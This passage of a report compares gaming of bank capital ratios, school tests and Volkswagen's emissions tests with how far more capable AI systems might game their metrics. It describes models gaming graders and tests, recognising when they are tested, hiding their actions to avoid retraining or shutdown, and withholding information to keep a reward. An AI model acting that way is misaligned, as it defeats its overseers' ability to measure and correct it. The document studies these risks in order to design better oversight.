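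Damage to one category of questions may also not show up in overall averages. Yue and Vance compared runs in which models trained with strict judges and models trained with random rejections gave up on equally many questions overall. On new questions that they had previously answered correctly, the models trained with judges refused about 26 in every 100, and those trained with random rejections refused about 27. Accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" looked the same for both, even though the models trained with judges had stopped answering almost all questions in one category. The researchers found this loss because they tested that category separately, which requires somebody to suspect a problem there.

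Outside evidence is the most independent, but it often arrives late. If the company replaces its agent every three months, two more agents will have started work by the time it has the full six months of complaints about one agent's database. Replacing agents less often would help, as would physical tests with quick results, such as cutting the power, but neither would reveal damage designed to appear only after a year.

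These difficulties grow when the optimiser is far more capable than its measurers. No human reviewer can then follow the work, so changing the panel doesn't remove this shared weakness. AI judges that learned from human ratings may have inherited it. Counting lost records is still useful because it doesn't require understanding the work, provided the agent can't alter the count. The company can count them whether it accepts programs on twenty public tests or on a long rubric, so the best protection against an unnoticed decline doesn't require a richer target.

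## Which evidence from banks, schools and car testing still applies

Banking supervisors, education officials and environmental agencies have used simple metrics, richer metrics and outside checks for decades. But they were measuring organisations about as capable as themselves. Each of their results applies to a far more capable optimiser only if whatever limited the gaming would also limit that optimiser.

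### Two ratios for the same bank

A bank's capital is the money it has from shareholders rather than from borrowing, and it absorbs losses. Regulators compare capital with assets in two main ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides it by a total in which riskier assets count for more.

Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, made up of 60 in government bonds with a risk weight of 0 and 40 in company loans with a risk weight of 1. Its leverage ratio is 4/100 = 4%, and its risk-weighted ratio is 4/40 = 10%. If the bank sells the bonds and lends the money to shaky companies, its leverage ratio stays at 4%, because that ratio doesn't depend on how risky the assets are. If it instead persuades its supervisor to lower the weight on company loans to ½, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 20% with the same capital and assets.

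Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, used five risk weights and ran to 30 pages. Basel II, agreed in 2004, ran to 347 pages and encouraged banks to calculate risk weights with their own models. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) says that a large bank's models could easily contain several million parameters.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the risk-weighted ratio or the leverage ratio had given better warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Their sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks didn't differ significantly. The failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. When Haldane and Madouros used both ratios together to predict failure,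 only the leverage ratio helped.

The result was reversed among 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio didn't do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the minimum leverage ratio US banks already had to meet may have pushed them towards riskier assets, or that complex rules may work better for simple banks.

Their next test is evidence against the idea that complex rules suit simple banks. They fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health to random samples of these banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. Even with 1,000 banks in the sample, the model predicted failures less well than a single measure of liquidity. That makes gaming the more likely explanation, although the test didn't compare the two ratios directly.

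If that is right, the leverage ratio worked best where banks had the least reason to game it. Few countries outside North America had a leverage rule before the crisis, so for many of the large banks the ratio was an untargeted measure, like the alarms described earlier. Its success with those banks is weak evidence that it would work as a target.

Much of Haldane and Madouros's case for simple rules is about limited data, not gaming. A model with many parameters needs a lot of data, and financial crises are rare. In one of their simulations, even a model of the correct form needed about 400 years of daily prices to beat a much simpler one. Simple rules would keep this advantage even if every bank were honest, and a more capable optimiser wouldn't remove it.

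### Objections to the leverage ratio

After Haldane and Madouros presented their paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Erkki Liikanen of Finland's central bank asked whether simple limits should replace risk weights or be added to them. Adding them, he said, might make sense, but the result wouldn't be simple. The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* records his remarks.

Patrick Honohan of Ireland's central bank noticed that the proposal relied on supervisors' judgement. He thought a supervisor with wide discretion applies a very complex set of rules that nobody has written down, so banks can't game them. The economist Adam Posen saw this discretion as the weakest part of the paper, because he thought simple rules were meant to constrain supervisors. He and the economist John Taylor worried that banks would win supervisors over.

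A far more capable optimiser can't read rules that exist only in a supervisor's head, but it might infer them from past decisions. It might also be very good at persuading the supervisor.

A column on VoxEU compared a flat leverage ratio with building every seawall to the same height. It argued that banks can get round the ratio without complex finance, simply by lending to more speculative projects. The column recommended regulating banks through higher, risk-based requirements and using the leverage ratio to monitor them. Haldane and Madouros had mentioned the same weakness and suggested putting the leverage and risk-based ratios on a more equal footing. They also thought the planned minimum leverage ratio of 3% was too low, since the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

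Regulators now use both ratios. Basel III, the current international standard, requires banks to meet a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as well as the risk-weighted requirements. A revision agreed in 2017 also limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirements. A bank therefore can't make up for a poor leverage ratio with a good risk-weighted one. The drawback is that the leverage ratio requires as much capital for a safe bond as for a risky loan. In November 2025, US regulators eased the leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because it had discouraged them from dealing in government bonds.

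### Banks that estimated their own risk

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined what happened when German banks began in 2007 to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Under the new rules, a higher estimate means that the bank needs more capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones.

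This delay created a natural experiment. Two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year when only one of them had moved its loan to the new rules. Both estimated the firm's chance of default, but only the estimate for the loan under the new rules affected a bank's capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't.

Other findings also suggest gaming:

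- Banks charged at least as much interest on the loans under the new rules, so they seem to have known that these loans weren't safer.
- Estimates were lower at banks that were short of capital.
- The gap between estimates and real losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

If supervisors had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

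Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's risk estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules. Banks understated risk most on loans they made after the reform. They may have lent more to borrowers whose risk their models understated. This would not have required anyone to falsify figures, so a supervisor looking for altered ones would have found none. Training can similarly shift a language model towards answers that its judge overrates.

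This is evidence against complex metrics, but the number of parameters was only part of the problem. The banks also supplied the measurements, so using the metric meant trusting the banks being measured.

### Lehman's quarter-end sales

The leverage ratio also depends on figures that banks supply. Before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it used a transaction called Repo 105 to make its leverage look lower. Anton Valukas, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed, described the method in 2010:

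1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105 for every 100 of cash it received, and promised to buy them back within days.
2. Banks normally record such a deal as a loan, and the bonds stay among their assets. Because of the extra 5%, Lehman recorded it as a sale.
3. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so both its assets and its debts shrank.
4. It published its figures for the last day of the quarter.
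5. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

Lehman used this method to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet in the middle of 2008. It reported that its assets, after some exclusions, were 12.1 times its capital, when the true figure was 13.9. Investors and credit rating agencies watched this ratio closely.

The short, public formula didn't help outsiders, because they couldn't see the transactions behind it. Several people inside Lehman knew about them, and a senior vice president complained in writing four months before the collapse. The public learned the details only after Lehman failed and Valukas gained access to its records and staff.

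Regulators have long known how to make this trick harder. Haldane and Madouros mention that US banks had to report on surprise dates from 1869, to stop them from dressing up their accounts. Large US banks now calculate most of their main leverage ratio from a daily average. If a bank takes $50 billion of bonds off its balance sheet for seven days of a 91-day quarter, the average falls by less than $4 billion. The bank could still keep its assets low every day of the quarter, but then its leverage really would be lower.

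### School tests and a test that nobody teaches to

In the 1990s, Kentucky paid schools whose scores on a new state test rose enough. It could also take over schools whose scores did not improve, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. Scores rose quickly, and in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron asked whether pupils had really learned more.

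In mathematics, the gains between 1992 and 1996 were about four times as large on the state test as on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties for schools. In reading, fourth-graders gained roughly three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary) on the state test in two years, while their NAEP scores didn't rise. Some of the mathematics gains may reflect real learning, but most of the improvement on the state test didn't carry over to NAEP.

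Kentucky's test was fairly complicated at first, with portfolios of pupils' work and practical tasks, so the case is poor evidence that complicated school tests resist gaming better than simple ones.

NAEP has weaknesses too. When Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, critics suspected that schools had excluded more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher used the state's own high-stakes reading test to check the NAEP audit, by looking at how similar pupils had done on the state test. The gains held up.

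Chicago introduced a similar policy in 1996 and placed 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2005) attributes most of the rise to test-specific skills and to pupils trying harder. Scores on a low-stakes state exam didn't rise comparably. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made some repeat a year early and spent less time on science and social studies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks predicts the loss of time for science.

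The gap between the two kinds of test has persisted, though it is smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the US between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier estimate for 26 states between 2003 and 2005 was 0.08. Teaching to the test and cheating could explain part of the gap, but so could real progress in subjects that only the state tests cover.

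NAEP is hard to teach to because it tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, and each pupil answers only some of the questions. This design also makes its results less precise, and reardon and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in two-year NAEP trends between states is noise. They show that state tests, which are more precise but biased upward, can improve estimates of progress when researchers correct for the bias. The correction works because the bias has been fairly steady, and a more capable optimiser might make it less steady.

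### How Volkswagen recognised the test

US regulators tested the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised this test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

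The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions in everyday driving. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test exceeded the emissions limit on the road, one by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the method wasn't at fault.

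The measurement alone didn't end the gaming. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. By then, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has required on-road tests for new models since 2017.

In Volkswagen's case, the laboratory test measured the right quantity accurately, but it failed because the optimiser could detect the test. The on-road test worked even though it also had only one criterion, so the case supports measuring in ordinary conditions more than it supports adding criteria.

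### What limited the gaming

In these cases, at least six things prevented, slowed or exposed gaming. A far more capable optimiser would remove some of them.

*Search effort.* A bank has to pay specialists to find weaknesses in a rule, and a teacher can try only a few ways of preparing a class each year, but an AI agent can try thousands of programs overnight. Surprise dates and daily averages work differently, by forcing anyone who cheats to keep up a false appearance all the time. That protection lasts longer, but only while constant faking is harder than honest work.

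Lehman needed traders, accountants, lawyers and other banks as accomplices, and Volkswagen needed engineers. Any of them could have revealed the deception. This was a weak safeguard even among people, since Lehman ignored a warning from its own executive and Volkswagen kept its secret for years. An AI system that can do all the work alone, or with copies of itself, doesn't need human accomplices.

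Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in penalties and some of its staff went to prison. The prospect of punishment didn't stop them, but it may well have stopped others. Punishment deters an AI system only if the penalty would set back the system's goals and the system expects to be caught. Developers can threaten to retrain it or shut it down, but if its goals give it a reason to avoid this, they also give it a reason to hide what it does.

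The gap between state test and NAEP scores grew slowly enough that an audit every two years could reveal it. The language model learned to satisfy a judge with single brackets within about 450 training iterations, so an audit on the schools' schedule would come far too late.

Some metrics are protected because the people being measured have no reason to game them. Schools gain nothing from a higher NAEP score, and many large banks had no leverage ratio to meet before 2008. This protection can last however capable the optimiser becomes, as long as the measure doesn't become a target and the optimiser doesn't expect anybody to act on it. A bank that expects higher capital requirements after a bad reading has a reason to improve the reading.

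A metric is harder to game when the optimiser can't alter the measurement. Volkswagen's software couldn't alter the test equipment that engineers had put in the car, and a bank can't easily change whether its borrowers repay. This protection can also survive against a more capable optimiser, but such an optimiser can change or detect more measurements. A car with better sensors might have noticed the extra weight in the boot or the tube on its exhaust. Several AI models can already recognise many tests, so a measurement is safe only if the optimiser can neither change it nor tell when it is happening.

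The interest rates in the German study are harder to classify. They revealed the true risk because a bank loses money if it charges risky borrowers too little, so it needed an accurate estimate for its own use even while it reported a lower one. An AI agent may also need accurate information about its own work, and developers could look for it in the agent's records. But if the agent knew they were looking, it would have a reason to keep that information out.

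### Whether only the failures carry over

These cases suggest a simple rule for using human evidence, which is that failures under weak pressure carry over to stronger optimisers while successes don't. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A metric failed because a bank or a school found a way to raise its score without serving the goal.
2. A far more capable optimiser could find the same way, and probably others.
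3. A metric that survived did so because nobody found such a way or could afford to use it, and a more capable optimiser might.

This is a good rule for judging what an optimiser could do. If Volkswagen's engineers could write software that recognised a published test, people should assume that a superhuman system could too. But the rule has exceptions, because it doesn't cover the optimiser's goals and it assumes that the measurers have no new tools.

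Developers can shape an AI system's motives in ways that a regulator can't shape a bank's. A regulator has to accept that shareholders prefer lower capital requirements, but developers choose what a model learns from, can run it thousands of times in the same situation, and can retrain it. Released models already differ widely in how often they game their graders, so training makes some difference. But shaping and checking motives also requires metrics, which a model can game.

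Measurers can also use AI. At many banks, German supervisors had to approve and monitor more than 100 models, each with numerous parameters. A program could compare every pair of estimates for the same borrower, much as Behn and colleagues did, and report suspicious gaps within days. At Jackson Hole in 2012, James McAndrews asked whether cheaper data and computing had weakened the case for simple rules. A better example of measurers using AI is the quick repair of Lean's kernel after people used AI to find its faults. This exception is stronger where anyone can recognise a fault once they see it than where people would have to trust an AI system's word that something is wrong.

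Some failures may also shrink because a more capable optimiser has more time and effort to spend. Chicago's teachers took time from science because the school day has limited hours. An agent with a hundred times the budget might handle both the measured and the unmeasured parts of a task well, as in Wang and Huang's model. A bigger budget doesn't help if the optimiser gains by damaging something the metric omits.

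Some past successes still apply to a far more capable optimiser because they don't rely on its being slow or afraid. A sound proof checker rejects false proofs because of logic, and a copy of customers' records on a disconnected disk is safe from any program that can't reach the disk. Both safeguards still need checking, because the proof checker may be implemented incorrectly and the disk may not really be disconnected.

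### The dispute over smarter agents

Economists have studied for decades how people can get good work from agents who know more than they do. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this research gives no reason to expect disaster from more capable AI.

He was replying to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that is close to this report's subject. In it, AI gets much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods, while progress on goals that are hard to measure falls behind. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and the police reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

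Hanson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can earn extra, which economists call agency rents, when their employers can't see everything they know and do.
2. These rents and other losses from delegation probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent produces twice as much, the employer may lose about twice as much, but still comes out ahead.
3. Christiano's scenario requires losses that grow so much faster that people end up worse off than before.
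4. The research hasn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are usually modest.
5. Anyone who thinks AI is a special case therefore has to show why.

He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers.

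Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson with a list of child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong thinks economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish serious abuse. If so, Hanson's argument depends on whether institutions could still detect and punish abuse by a powerful AI system.

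A list of deposed child rulers can't settle this because, as one reader pointed out, the useful comparison is between how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones. If child rulers didn't lose theirs more often, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter less than Armstrong suggests.

The fourth step is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. A perfectly rational agent in an economic model chooses the best of the actions the economist gave it. If those actions are "work hard" and "do little", the agent can't forge the results, however rational it is. The capability that matters here is mainly the ability to find actions that nobody listed. Models in which the agent is more capable than the employer are rare, and in most models the employer knows every action the agent could take.

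Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts is an important exception because it holds even when the agent can take actions that the contract's designer doesn't know about. This partly supports Hanson, but the guarantee fails if one of those actions is an easy way to fake the output.

Hanson's argument also depends heavily on "all else equal." He lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, agents that are difficult to replace, and agents that can easily coordinate. A far more capable system could well bring about all three, because its work would be harder to follow, there might be no comparable system to replace it, and its copies could cooperate. But competition between AI systems might keep rents low if they don't collude.

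Christiano's scenario may not require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years and later use the influence they had gained in ways no contract covers. Economic models of delegation cover how much an agent can earn, but little of what it does with the money.

Hanson is therefore right that the research doesn't show that smarter agents are more dangerous. But it can't show that they are safe either, because it mostly assumes that employers know what agents can do and that courts can enforce contracts. A far more capable optimiser would make both assumptions less reliable.

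### The norms and courts behind a short contract

Human agreements often look like simple metrics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Both parties still expect certain answers, and a court could supply those answers if the parties disagreed.

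A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have concluded that people can rarely write one. They can't foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time and money. A court can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can prove. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to have a judge decide later with better information.

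Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions for AI have gaps for much the same reasons, and that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. They mention a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling to hit them and never finished the race.

People manage with incomplete contracts because institutions and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose the company hires a contractor on a one-page agreement to make its database faster. The agreement doesn't forbid him to delete the customers' backups, but he knows he mustn't. If he did it anyway, the company could sue him, other clients would avoid him, and he would probably feel ashamed. The agreement can be short because its trusted base includes the courts, the contractor's reputation and his conscience.

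This weakens a common argument for simple metrics. A short rule's success among people is poor evidence that it would work without other rules and checks to support it. The leverage ratio, for example, fits on one line but relies on accounting standards, auditors and laws against fraud. When Lehman got round those safeguards, its reported ratio misled investors.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do, by drawing on norms and law. Language models have since learned far more about what people expect than the boat-racing system knew. But METR found models that knowingly gamed their tests, so knowing a norm isn't enough. People follow the norms they know because they want to be decent and because they face sanctions if they don't. Training might give an AI system something like the desire to be decent, but sanctions work only while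 people can detect a breach and act on it.

Renegotiation has a similar limit. Developers can release a system with a rough reward and correct the reward as they learn more, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects its reward to change may withhold information to keep the old one. A judge who fills the gaps later is useful only if he can understand what the system did.

The table lists what limited or exposed gaming in each case and whether it would survive a far more capable optimiser:

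| Case | Safeguard | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio as a predictor of failure at large banks | Many of the banks had no such ratio to meet | Yes, while nothing the optimiser wants depends on the measure |
| Lehman's quarter-end sales | Surprise dates or daily averages, which make a false appearance costly | Partly, because the optimiser may find a cheap permanent fake |
| German banks' risk estimates | Actual defaults, and interest rates that banks set for their own purposes | Defaults, if the optimiser can't alter the records; interest rates, only while it needs them to be accurate |
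| Kentucky's and Chicago's test scores | A separate low-stakes test, and slow adaptation by schools | The separate test, while it stays low-stakes; slow adaptation doesn't |
| Volkswagen's emissions | Measurement on the road, and the power to refuse approval | The measurement, if the optimiser can't recognise or alter it; the power, while people can enforce it |
| Short contracts between people | Shared norms, reputation and courts | Knowledge of the norms does; willingness to follow them depends on training, and sanctions depend on detection |
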